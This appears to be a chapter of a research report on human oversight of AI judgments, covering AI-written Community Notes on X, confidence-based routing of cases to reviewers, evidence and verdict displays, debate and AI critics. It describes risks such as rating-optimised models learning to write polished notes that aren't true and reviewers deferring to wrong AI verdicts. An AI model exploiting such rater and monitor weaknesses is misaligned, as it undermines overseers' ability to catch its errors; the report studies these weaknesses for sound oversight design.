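After the entry test, results determine how much an AI writer may submit:

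hit rate = (helpful − not helpful) / all notes

An AI writer with 100 notes, of which raters found 18 helpful and 3 not helpful, has a hit rate of 15 percent (helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, as a share of the total) and can submit about 200 notes a day. The daily limit is 50 at a hit rate of 10 percent and reaches its maximum of 500 at 20 percent. If eight of the writer's last ten verdicts are "not helpful", the limit drops to two. Human writers have no quota. Among their notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict, 10.4 percent are helpful and 9.0 percent are not helpful. An AI with that record could submit about five notes a day.

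The quota gives the operators of AI writers an incentive to improve their systems, which partly makes up for the language model's own lack of incentive. It also rewards operators for pleasing raters by any means that works. X's *Community Notes* documentation tells developers how to have a draft evaluated before submitting it. Before anyone reads a note, the Community Writer generates up to three drafts with each of its two writing models and keeps the one from each that scores best on the entry test's opinion model.

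**Setting the default and deciding.** Raters call a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which the system counts as 1, 0.5 and 0. The core of the scoring formula predicts each rating from four parts:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

The term μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generously the rater rates notes in general. The product f_u·f_n captures how well the rater's viewpoint fits the note's. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's helpfulness score. If only one side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the approval and i_n stays low. Laprevotte (2026) explains in *Needs More Ratings* that X shows a note when i_n reaches 0.40, the note's viewpoint score is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some further checks.

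The formula holds back notes with few ratings by treating every note as though it started with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. With k actual ratings,

i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

where r is the average of what is left of the ratings after subtracting the other three terms. A note with 10 ratings needs an r of about 0.76 to reach 0.40. One with 100 ratings needs only about 0.44. This protects the system against a handful of friendly votes, but it also keeps many good notes hidden. In a reconstruction of the scorer, Laprevotte found 178,783 unresolved notes that would have reached 0.40 if they had received more ratings like the ones they had. Among the older ones, 44.3 percent received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

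The default therefore settles most cases. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports that 71.5 percent of AI notes stayed unresolved in the seven months to March 2026, while 18.0 percent became visible and only 2.3 percent received a "not helpful" verdict. Why so many notes stay unresolved is disputed. R Street found that 7,040 of the 31,464 AI notes were unresolved because they had too few ratings, and blamed most of the other unresolved ones on a filter that stops notes with one-sided support. Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of all unresolved notes in June had fewer than ten ratings.

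Raters supply the votes, but X chooses the rule for publishing notes, and a different rule can support a quite different set of public notes from the same votes. Laprevotte applied to 857,256 notes a rule that publishes a note if its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes X has already published. This rule published 75.4 percent of the notes X had published, plus 35,945 others. Raters drawn from a population sample graded the added notes about as highly as those that only X's rule published.

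Under X's formula, a favorable rating can also count against a note, which raters could hardly guess. This can happen when the rater is usually generous, because less than 0.40 of the rating may remain after the formula subtracts the other terms. Someone trying to help a borderline note could therefore push it below the threshold.

**Overriding and appeals.** A note's status can change for two weeks after the note is written, and then it locks permanently. Until then, new ratings can correct a mistaken status, but organized groups can also manipulate it. Columbia Journalism Review describes a note refuting a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy that became visible about three hours after it was proposed. The account behind the claim asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote the note down, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The magazine's researchers found at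 least twenty similar requests from that channel and one other.

The Community Writer also checks the ratings on its notes every 60 seconds and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Deleting them saves raters' time, and deleted notes still count against the quota, but it makes the number of rejections hard to interpret. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring effective authority partly by how often principals overrule agents, with a correction for agents who never propose anything they expect to be overruled. The Community Writer's low rejection rate needs the same correction, because it partly reflects raters' influence on which notes the writer withdraws.

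**Retraining.** The Community Writer's main writing model and one of its filters have extra training on Community Notes data. Another filter compares each draft with the writer's 100 most recent helpful notes and 100 recent failures. X forbids outside developers to use its interfaces or content to train foundation or frontier models, so the platform's own team seems able to retrain its models in ways that its competitors largely can't.

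### Half the visible notes from one writer

In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 percent of the notes proposed on X and 52 percent of those shown, while using 22 percent of the ratings. Its notes received 55 percent of all views of helpful notes. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had only AI notes and 30 percent had only human ones. Miller and colleagues froze the system's code and models during the four-week measurement period to keep the measurements stable.

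The 22 percent is a saving of volunteers' time, as the paper says. By the paper's figures, the Community Writer needed about a quarter as many ratings per note shown as all other writers combined. Much of the difference presumably comes from spending fewer ratings on notes that fail. The difference still means that people outside the company contributed less judgment per visible note to the largest proposer's output than to everyone else's.

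The 42 percent figure has more than one possible explanation. Miller and colleagues take it as a sign that contributors saw the AI note, found it helpful and felt no need to write another. It could also mean that contributors never came across the post, or had lost the habit of writing notes because an AI usually wrote one first. On posts where both the Community Writer and someone else proposed a note, the Community Writer was first 60 percent of the time. R Street found that human output held steady at roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month, which suggests that human writing has not collapsed. But its data end in March 2026, when AI writers together still produced only 12.7 percent of that month's notes.

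Soon after the launch, Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of each day's visible notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3 percent of them, according to the news site Indicator, which described this as power passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". The June figures suggest a different worry, since more than half of the visible notes came from the Community Writer, which is run by the team that also sets the rules. The team says the writer uses only the public interface and faces the same entry test, quotas and scoring as any other AI writer, and it has released the code. This makes favoritism easier to detect, but the team can still rewrite the rules.

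### How the AI notes compare

Li and Bakker ran the closest thing to an independent field test. They built an AI writer and used it to submit 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts between November 2025 and January 2026. They then used 108,169 ratings to compare these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Neither works for X, though both had coauthored an earlier paper with members of its Community Notes team.

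In the raw outcomes, X showed 13.07 percent of the AI notes and 18.02 percent of the human notes, but raters found only 1.12 percent of the AI notes "not helpful", compared with 4.13 percent of the human notes.

Timing confounds both numbers. The AI could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, and on posts with both kinds of note, 66.0 percent of the human notes came first. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the scoring formula penalizes notes with few ratings. Someone who rates two notes on the same post may also judge the second using what they learned from the first.

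Li and Bakker accounted for the timing in two ways. First, they modeled individual ratings and found that moderate raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes on a scale from 0 to 1. The advantage shrank toward both political extremes, and faster on the right. Second, they recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes averaged 0.21 and human notes 0.18, with no significant difference in how many would have become visible. Among people who rated both an AI and a human note on the same post, 71.0 percent of comparisons were ties, and the AI note won 54.4 percent of the rest. The advantage looks real but small. The evidence also covers only one AI writer, and raters could see that its notes came from an AI.

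Raters credited the AI notes with better sources and more neutral language. In critical ratings, however, they called AI notes incorrect about as often as human ones (24.0 and 22.6 percent, not a significant difference) and were more likely to say the AI note wasn't needed (36.6 percent against 25.7). This often happened when the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally. R Street found the same weakness across AI writers and noted that the interface lets AI writers write only about posts they label misleading, whereas human writers can also add context to posts they consider accurate.

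A language model drafts and revises X's newer notes. Contributors can object before the text is final, but the system decides which of their suggestions to use. De and colleagues examined all 19,146 versions of these notes up to May 5, 2026, using a language model to judge whether each revision reflected a given suggestion. The system adopted 37.7 percent of criticisms of sources and 31.3 percent of editing suggestions, but only 1.2 percent of value judgments and 4 percent of objections to using AI at all. About a fifth of the suggestions concerned whether the post needed a note, and the system rarely adopted these.

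Few revisions reflected raters' most common complaint, that a note was unnecessary. In those that did, helpfulness scores rose by an estimated 0.086, a useful step toward a threshold of 0.40. This estimate is an association based on only 285 revisions of all kinds, so it may not hold up.

Final versions scored higher than first drafts, which suggests that the feedback helped. But only 1.8 percent of these notes became visible, compared with 14.1 percent of ordinary AI notes and 9.0 percent of human ones. They had a median of just five raters, and most people who rated the first version didn't rate the second. Those who took part were mostly experienced raters with more polarized rating histories than other raters. Contributors evidently gain little influence from a right to comment if few of them use it and the system decides which comments count.

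### Do users stay in control?

The designers answer by pointing to the final vote. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* argues that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, regardless of who drafts them. Miller and colleagues likewise reply that AI changed how notes get written, but contributors' ratings still determine which ones X shows. This argument has considerable merit. In each of the four feeds, for about nine in ten posts on which the Community Writer submitted a note, none of its notes ended up rated helpful, so raters are not approving its notes automatically.

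But raters can vote only on the notes that reach them. The AI increasingly chooses the posts, selects the wording and withdraws notes before voting ends. Contributors can write their own note if they think something is missing, but they never see the drafts the filters rejected.

The designers reply that the community steers these steps too, because users' requests fill the feeds and past ratings train the models. This influence is real, but it depends on a prediction of what raters want, and the prediction is often wrong. The largest feed included 73.4 percent of the posts on which people wrote a helpful note. After the Community Writer's model filtered out posts as unpromising, 55.8 percent remained. The model had therefore discarded about a quarter of the posts in the feed on which people wrote a helpful note.

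Another limit of training on approved notes is that the model learns what raters approve of, which includes accuracy only as far as raters can recognize it. Miller and colleagues cite a study, published in 2024 before X admitted AI writers, in which 97 percent of the examined notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. But the vote against the Jacqueline Kennedy note shows how far ratings can depart from the evidence, and simulations cited by Laprevotte suggest that 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could suppress accurate notes.

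The designers anticipated the problem in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, which warns that models rewarded for helpfulness may learn to write polished, well-sourced notes that aren't true, and that raters may find such notes increasingly hard to spot. It also lists overloaded raters, discouraged human writers and bland, uniform notes as risks. Its suggestions include checking that each rater is a distinct person, rewarding models for notes that depart from the usual style, and having one AI argue for a note and another against it while the rater judges the debate. The debate might well help raters find errors, but they would then depend on AI for the case against a note as well as for the note itself.

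For now, users have a strong veto over which notes X publishes and a weaker, mostly indirect influence over which notes they get to rate. Ratings alone can't show how effective that indirect influence is. To find out, X could send raters a random sample of the drafts its filters discard and have fact-checkers examine a random sample of the notes it shows. The Community Writer already submits a second note on a random 10 percent of posts where both of its writing models produce an acceptable draft, so sampling the discarded drafts should not require much new engineering.

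## Choosing which cases people judge and what the AI shows them

The usual routing rule sends people the cases on which the AI is least confident, as the Stockholm grader does. The workflow's designer also has to decide whether to show people the AI's verdict, its reasons, its sources, or nothing. The two choices affect each other, because a display that helps when the AI is usually right can do harm on the doubtful cases that routing selects.

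### Routing by confidence, step by step

The first step is to get a confidence score for each judgment and check how often judgments with that score are right. A developer can ask the model how sure it is, or run it many times on the same case and count how often it gives the same answer. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) gives the standard definition of a trustworthy, or calibrated, score: predictions with confidence p are correct with probability p. Of 100 marks with a confidence of 0.7, about 70 should be right. Raw scores are often poorly calibrated, so developers correct them using cases with known answers. If marks with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right only 75 percent of the time, their corrected score is 0.75.

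Next comes the threshold. The developer takes cases that both people and the AI have judged, tries a range of thresholds, and works out how accurate the combined answers would be at each. Raising the threshold pays as long as people do better than the AI on the extra cases it sends them. Once the system is running, the AI's answer stands for every case above the threshold and people judge the rest. Compared with the AI alone,

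gain = s × (h − a)

where s is the share of cases that go to people, h is people's accuracy on those cases, and a is the AI's accuracy on the same cases.

Routing therefore works only if people judge the routed cases better than the AI does, though they can be worse overall. Low confidence scores must also pick out the cases the AI gets wrong.

Calibration doesn't guarantee the second condition. A grader that is right 80 percent of the time and reports 0.8 for every mark is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to check one mark before another. Correcting the scores doesn't help much either, because the usual corrections keep the cases in the same order. Routing requires discrimination, which researchers measure with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

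*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a stage in which an unsure AI searches the web and judges again, and only the cases that remain doubtful go to a person. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) proposes a second model that predicts where the first will err. "Learning to defer" methods train the routing rule itself, and some also choose which of several experts should get a case. Some of these methods offer statistical guarantees, but according to *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), guarantees designed for choosing between two answers fail with more candidates, because higher confidence then no longer reliably means a lower risk of disagreeing with people.

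### A study in which routing worked

Routing succeeded most clearly in a fact-checking study that Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in October 2025, where it raised accuracy from 87.7 percent for the AI alone to 89.3 percent. The study used 1,918 sentences from real answers that Google's chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers determined the correct labels by majority vote.

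The AI was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with extra training. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out verbatim quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, threw out the badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict of the rest. Its confidence score was the share of runs that agreed with the majority, and this score was fairly well calibrated.

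The human raters were crowd workers who could search the web but had no help from the AI. At a threshold of 0.62, they received 280 sentences, or 14.6 percent of the total. Their majority vote was right on 71.3 percent of these, and the AI was right on 60.5 percent. Using the majority vote for these sentences therefore raised overall accuracy by about 1.6 points (0.146 × 10.8) over the AI alone.

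This routing misses the errors the AI makes confidently. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 111 of them were among the 280 sentences routed to people. The other 125 or so scored above the threshold, so nobody reviewed them. Even if the reviewers had made no mistakes, overall accuracy could have risen only to about 93.5 percent.

Sending people more sentences wouldn't have fixed this, since the AI was more accurate than they were in that range. The gain disappeared at thresholds above about 0.74. These errors are easy to overlook because human judgments on routed cases don't measure the AI's accuracy on the rest. People therefore have to judge some of the confident cases too.

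### What the reviewer should see

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could still help people on the cases where it was the weaker judge. They tested nine kinds of assistance against an unaided group, with about 72 people in each of the ten groups. One group saw only search results, and another saw search results plus quotations selected by the AI, called evidence. Six groups saw various combinations of evidence with reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw a one-turn debate, in which one AI output argued that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. Every display carried a warning that the information could be misleading.

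The table gives the percentage of individual ratings that were correct on the 280 routed sentences. The "about 45" is calculated from the other figures.

| What raters saw | All routed sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results only | 68.7 | No measurable change | No measurable change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
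| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | About 45 |
| One-turn debate | 64.9 | No measurable change | No measurable change |

The last column is in effect the catch rate, and the column before it is one minus the wrongful change rate. Showing people only the evidence improved their accuracy when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict improved accuracy further when the AI was right but lowered it to below 50% when the AI was wrong. A verdict with a confidence score but no reasoning also misled people. A verdict alone lowered accuracy on the AI's errors, but by too little to rule out chance.

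The likely explanation is that the search was often useful even when the conclusion was wrong. Raters can simply agree with a finished argument, but they have to decide for themselves whether a quotation supports the sentence. They may have ignored the debate display because it had about twice as much text as the next longest one.

The evidence for the winning display is weaker than it looks in the table. Its overall advantage over no assistance had a p-value of 0.023, which isn't very strong when nine displays are compared with the same baseline. It was significantly better than only two of the other displays, debate and the verdict with confidence.

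Raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent of their ratings right. On the sentences the AI got wrong, this incentive raised the accuracy of unaided raters from about 61 to 67 percent, but raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed it when it was wrong. Every kind of assistance also made raters slower, and those who saw only search results took the longest.

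The researchers ran another round with 264 people to combine evidence with majority voting. The majority was now right on 84.5 percent of the routed sentences, and the whole system reached 91.3 percent, up from 89.3 percent with unaided people. But the 89.3 percent came from the first round, and the new round was open to people from the earlier experiments, so many of its raters may have had practice.

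A later wave suggests that practice mattered a lot. By then individuals without assistance were right on 82.7 percent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 percent, and routing with their majority vote reached 90.3 percent. Adding evidence made no real difference, at 90.5 percent. The fullest display, with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the routed sentences from 74.1 percent to 70.0 percent. With that display, the routed system scored 88.9 percent, still above the AI alone.

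These results come from one yes/no task, one AI model that is now old, and crowd workers who were not selected for fact-checking skill. Professionals would presumably behave more like the practised raters, for whom the assistance did not help or did harm. The researchers also chose the threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which inflates it. The effect is probably small, since practised raters did about as well with a threshold of 0.70 as with 0.62.

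### Two attempts to extend the result

Rishub Jain, who co-led the DeepMind study, also led two follow-ups on a wider range of tasks, and both found much smaller gains. The first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), tested routing on 1,586 questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On the test portion, the AI (GPT-5-mini) was right 68.9 percent of the time, and people's majority vote was right 49.9 percent of the time. The best routing rule reached 69.3 percent, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from zero.

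Both conditions for a gain were poorly met. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence had an AUROC of about 0.5, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. These tasks were also among those where people had the most to add. In one dataset, people were good at noticing social engineering, while the AI was better at technical threats.

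Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, chose tasks on which people and the AI were closer: 3,957 questions, with three raters per question. They separated two quantities that overall accuracy hides:

opportunity = share of all cases where people are right and the AI is wrong

risk = share of all cases where the AI is right and people are wrong

For Anthropic's model Sonnet and unaided people, the opportunity was 12.7 percent and the risk 15.5 percent. A perfect router would take every opportunity and avoid every risk, raising accuracy from the AI's 65.3 percent to 78.0. The real routers achieved almost none of this gain. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence signals, corrections and human-AI pairings. Even when they picked the best-scoring routing rule for each combination afterwards, the average result was 0.3 points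 worse than using either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

The AI's stated confidence was somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Google's Gemini. This evidently isn't enough when people also make mistakes and their own confidence is a poor guide. Anyone planning to route cases by confidence should therefore measure AUROC separately for each kind of case, since the confidence score can be useless for one kind even when the average AUROC is respectable.

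Both follow-ups also tested AI assistance and found that suggested answers help mainly when they are right. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the AI's 37.7. The rise was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong.

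Shi and colleagues went further in trying to prevent deference by showing three candidate answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. People's accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong still fell, from 36.7 percent without assistance to 20.6 percent with it. When the AI's top answer was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11 percent of the time in a dataset about lying AI models and 16 percent in one about emotional conversations.

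These comparisons weren't randomised, and in two of the datasets the assistant lacked the web search that the AI had, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Its direction agrees with the DeepMind result for displays with verdicts. Neither follow-up tested showing people evidence without answers, which Shi and colleagues recommend as a starting point for further work.

Another approach splits each question into parts and shows people only the parts the AI is unsure about. Xu and colleagues found that this raised people's accuracy by 10 to 25 points in three datasets but did not help them detect deception. The AI split up the surface content of a conversation, such as gardening advice, so none of the parts covered whether the AI in the conversation was being deceptive. Splitting a case is itself a proposal about what matters in it, and a reviewer who sees only the parts is unlikely to notice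 a bad split.

### Do people read the evidence?

Reviewers may not open the evidence they are given, and then it can't help them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an earlier experiment in which people clicked on at least one listed source only 22 to 28 percent of the time. In their own experiment, 208 crowd workers judged whether to use an AI's verdict on a claim or do more research. Each claim came with two source documents that opened inside the same window.

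Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. But they used the documents less when the screen also showed a written explanation of the AI's verdict or uncertainty. The more people trusted the AI, the more they relied on its explanations and the less they relied on the documents. So an explanation can replace checking, especially among people who trust the AI more, who most need to check.

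A trial run had a similar result. When participants had unlimited time and only had to say whether the claim was true, they often read the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use the AI's output, so they then added a time limit and changed the question. A school that wants teachers to judge the answer itself could instead ask them for a mark, with no button for accepting the AI's.

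Better-organised explanations may not make people's judgements more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that people use to check an AI agent's work, so that it spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change, so user satisfaction would have been a poor test of the design.

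Experts can also spot an error and still not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI ratings of teaching videos, some with planted errors. They disagreed with 44 percent of the planted errors and 10 percent of the correct ratings, but revised their own ratings in 21 percent of cases with a planted error and 17 percent of cases where the AI was right. A log of changed ratings would have left out many of the errors they noticed.

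### Debates with more than one turn

The one-turn debate did poorly in the DeepMind study, but it was crude because the AI had no training in arguing both sides and neither side could answer the other. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gave two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 three turns each, of at most 100 words. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, and the researchers balanced the sample so that about half the judges started with a mistaken belief.

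People's accuracy rose from 41.3 percent before the debate to 57.6 percent after it. With a single AI adviser that argued for one answer and took questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3 percent before, 48.8 percent after). *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study of COVID-19 claims, also found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser.

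This suggests that debate works better than a one-sided case, but that is a weak standard. With two possible answers, 57.6 percent is not far above guessing. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was far from statistically significant. Neither experiment compared debate with plain evidence, which did better than debate in the DeepMind study.

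*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that when the judge was another AI, debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the arguments. Both conditions plausibly apply to human judges too. The first condition often isn't met in cases sent to people because the AI is the weaker judge.

### AI that proposes criticisms

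An AI can also propose faults and leave the verdict to the reviewer. The best-known early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built to help the people who rate its models' code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how they trained it:

1. Contractors edited code written by ChatGPT to insert subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
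2. The contractors compared several critiques of the altered code. Since they knew where the bug was, they could tell which critiques had found it.
3. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings, then trained the critic to score well on it.
4. For each new piece of code, the system generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the best predicted rating plus an adjustable bonus for each passage it criticised.

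Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found many more of the inserted bugs than contractors reviewing code without help. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

Raising the bonus in step 4 produces longer critiques that find more real bugs but also include more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The researchers could choose a point on this trade-off without retraining, but they didn't know which point would give the best ratings in the end.

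McAleese and colleagues also had contractors edit critiques that CriticGPT had drafted. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. The edited critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own and had fewer invented bugs. Jain and colleagues cite this as a case in which the human-AI team failed to beat the AI, while McAleese and colleagues say the team moved beyond what the AI could do alone. Both descriptions are fair, the first for comprehensiveness and the second for invented bugs. The contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, a role that suits reviewers who can check a specific complaint but wouldn't have found the bug themselves.

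The researchers also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, second raters who saw the critique found a serious flaw in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, second raters found a serious flaw in only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The gap probably exaggerates how much the critiques helped people notice flaws, because the 24 percent covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have accepted a critique because it sounded right. Still, a critic can clearly help find cases worth a second look.

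### What later critics have added

OpenAI's later code reviewer gives up some bug-finding to avoid wasting people's time. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers will bypass a noisy tool, however many bugs it finds. They judge a proposed finding by its expected value:

value = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that the finding is correct, S is what a correct finding saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the damage from a false alarm. The value is positive when

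p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. If missing a bug would waste an hour, a comment about it is worth showing when it has more than a 21 percent chance of being right. If missing a flaw would waste only 10 minutes, the chance has to be above 75 percent. An AI critic should therefore have a higher cut-off for trivial faults than for serious ones.

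The reviewer can also search the whole codebase and run code, which in OpenAI's tests led it to catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. Authors change their code after 52.7 percent of its comments. This shows that people find many of the comments useful, but it doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may take a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. They also keep the checks used in training separate from the reviewer that people see, because many more false alarms are acceptable in training.

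In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that human and AI peer reviewers made of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. 60.0 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms passed a combined measure of correctness, importance and supporting evidence, compared with 48.2 percent of those from each paper's top-rated human reviewer. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

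About 26 percent of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had. This is a strong reason to use an AI critic alongside human reviewers, but a weaker reason to use several, because different AI reviewers raised the same issues far more often than different people did. The AI reviewers typically erred by misunderstanding a subfield's methods or exaggerating minor problems. An expert can filter out these complaints fairly easily, but a layperson may not be able to.

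Critiques can also anchor people. In a pilot described in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who received the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who wrote their own critiques, had rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are too few to establish much, but anchoring would produce this narrower spread.

An AI critic can also choose which cases people judge. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes how the AAAI-26 conference used a second AI to look for problems in AI-written reviews, and people then inspected every review it flagged. This could catch errors even when the first AI was confident, at least where the two models make different errors. The organisers also checked a random sample of 100 reviews for invented citations, which doesn't depend on what the critic flags.

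If people can't judge the critique either, an AI can criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this on exam questions in mathematics and English. People who judged AI critiques were about 2 to 7 points more accurate than the AI had been at the previous stage. The gains are encouraging but modest, and each extra layer gives the reviewer more AI-written text.

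### A rule for choosing the display

The choice depends on how often the AI is right on the routed cases, which may be far below its overall accuracy. In the DeepMind study it was right on 60.5 percent of them. If p is now the AI's accuracy on routed cases, the earlier error formula, rewritten for accuracy, becomes

accuracy = p × (1 − o) + (1 − p) × c

In the DeepMind figures, evidence alone gave a catch rate c of 64.0 percent and a wrongful change rate o of 20.7 percent. With reasoning and a verdict added, the catch rate fell to about 45 percent and the wrongful change rate to about 14 percent.

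With those rates, showing only the evidence is better until the AI is right on about 74 percent of the routed cases. Above about 76 percent, the AI alone is more accurate than an individual reviewer with either display. Showing the verdict gives the most accurate result only between those two figures. The exact numbers won't carry over to other tasks, and a majority vote would raise the point at which the AI alone is more accurate. But the reason the range is narrow is general. A verdict helps most when the AI is usually right, and the reviewer then adds little.

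| On the routed cases | What to do |
|---|---|
| Unaided people beat the AI, and evidence doesn't improve them | Show the case alone, and avoid verdicts |
| People beat the AI, and evidence improves them | Show sources and quotations without a verdict |
| People and the AI are about equally accurate | Start with evidence, and add a verdict only if a test on these cases favours it |
| The AI beats people even when they have evidence | Route fewer cases, or find more skilled reviewers |
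| People can check a specific fault but seldom find it themselves | Show criticisms that point to a passage, and let the reviewer delete them |

When a person has to review cases on which the AI is more accurate, the display should depend on which mistakes do more harm. If the AI is right on 90 percent of the cases, the DeepMind rates imply that showing the verdict is better when all errors count equally. Showing only the evidence is better once missing an error does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as overturning a correct answer.

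To apply the rule, a school needs a sample of routed answers with marks it trusts. It should have some teachers mark them unaided and others with each display, then compare the results separately for answers the AI got right and those it got wrong. It should repeat the test when the AI changes or the teachers gain experience, since practice alone made the best display in the DeepMind study useless.

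## Setting the order of judgment and the cost of disagreeing

The designer of a workflow decides what reviewers see, when they see it, and how much work they must do to disagree with it. The timing and the required work can each change a reviewer's answer without adding any information about the case.

### Three orders and what they cost

In the usual order, the AI proposes a mark and the teacher accepts or changes it. The teacher can also mark the answer first, then see the AI's mark and decide whether to revise. In a third arrangement, the teacher marks first and the AI comments on the teacher's marking without proposing its own mark.

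The order of judgment greatly affects how long marking takes. Suppose a teacher needs 4 minutes to mark an answer from scratch, 1.5 minutes to check a proposed mark, and half a minute to compare a mark they have already given with the AI's. Without any AI, 1,000 answers take about 67 hours. The table assumes that an AI that only comments does so on about one answer in five, and that each comment takes a minute to deal with.

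| Order | Time for 1,000 answers | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|
| AI's mark, then the teacher's | 25 hours | The teacher's mark moves toward the AI's |
| Teacher's mark, then the AI's | 75 hours | The first mark is free of the AI's pull, but the final one may not be |
| Teacher's mark, then AI comments | 70 hours | Little pull if the comments contain no rival mark, but the teacher's own errors may stand |

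Judging before seeing the AI's proposal takes longer than working without AI, so it makes sense only if it improves the marks or the school needs the first marks for something else. A school could save time by asking markers to judge first on a random tenth of the answers and showing them the proposal first on the rest. This arrangement would take about 30 hours.

Showing people an AI recommendation before they decide can strongly influence their judgment. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a hiring experiment with simulated AI recommendations. Participants' choices showed little bias without recommendations, but when the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them about 90 percent of the time.

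Expertise only partly protects reviewers from wrong suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* summarizes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent and 20 percent correctly. Part of each gap comes from correct suggestions improving accuracy, so wrong suggestions probably lowered accuracy by less than the full gap compared with unaided reading.

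### Judging first

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is one form of "cognitive forcing", designing a task so that people can't agree without thinking. *To Trust or to Think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos with 199 online participants, tested three forms of it. Participants either answered first, waited for the AI's recommendation to appear, or had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations than displays that simply showed the recommendation with an explanation, but people disliked the designs that worked best. Because the main result pools the three forms, it is only indirect evidence about answering first.

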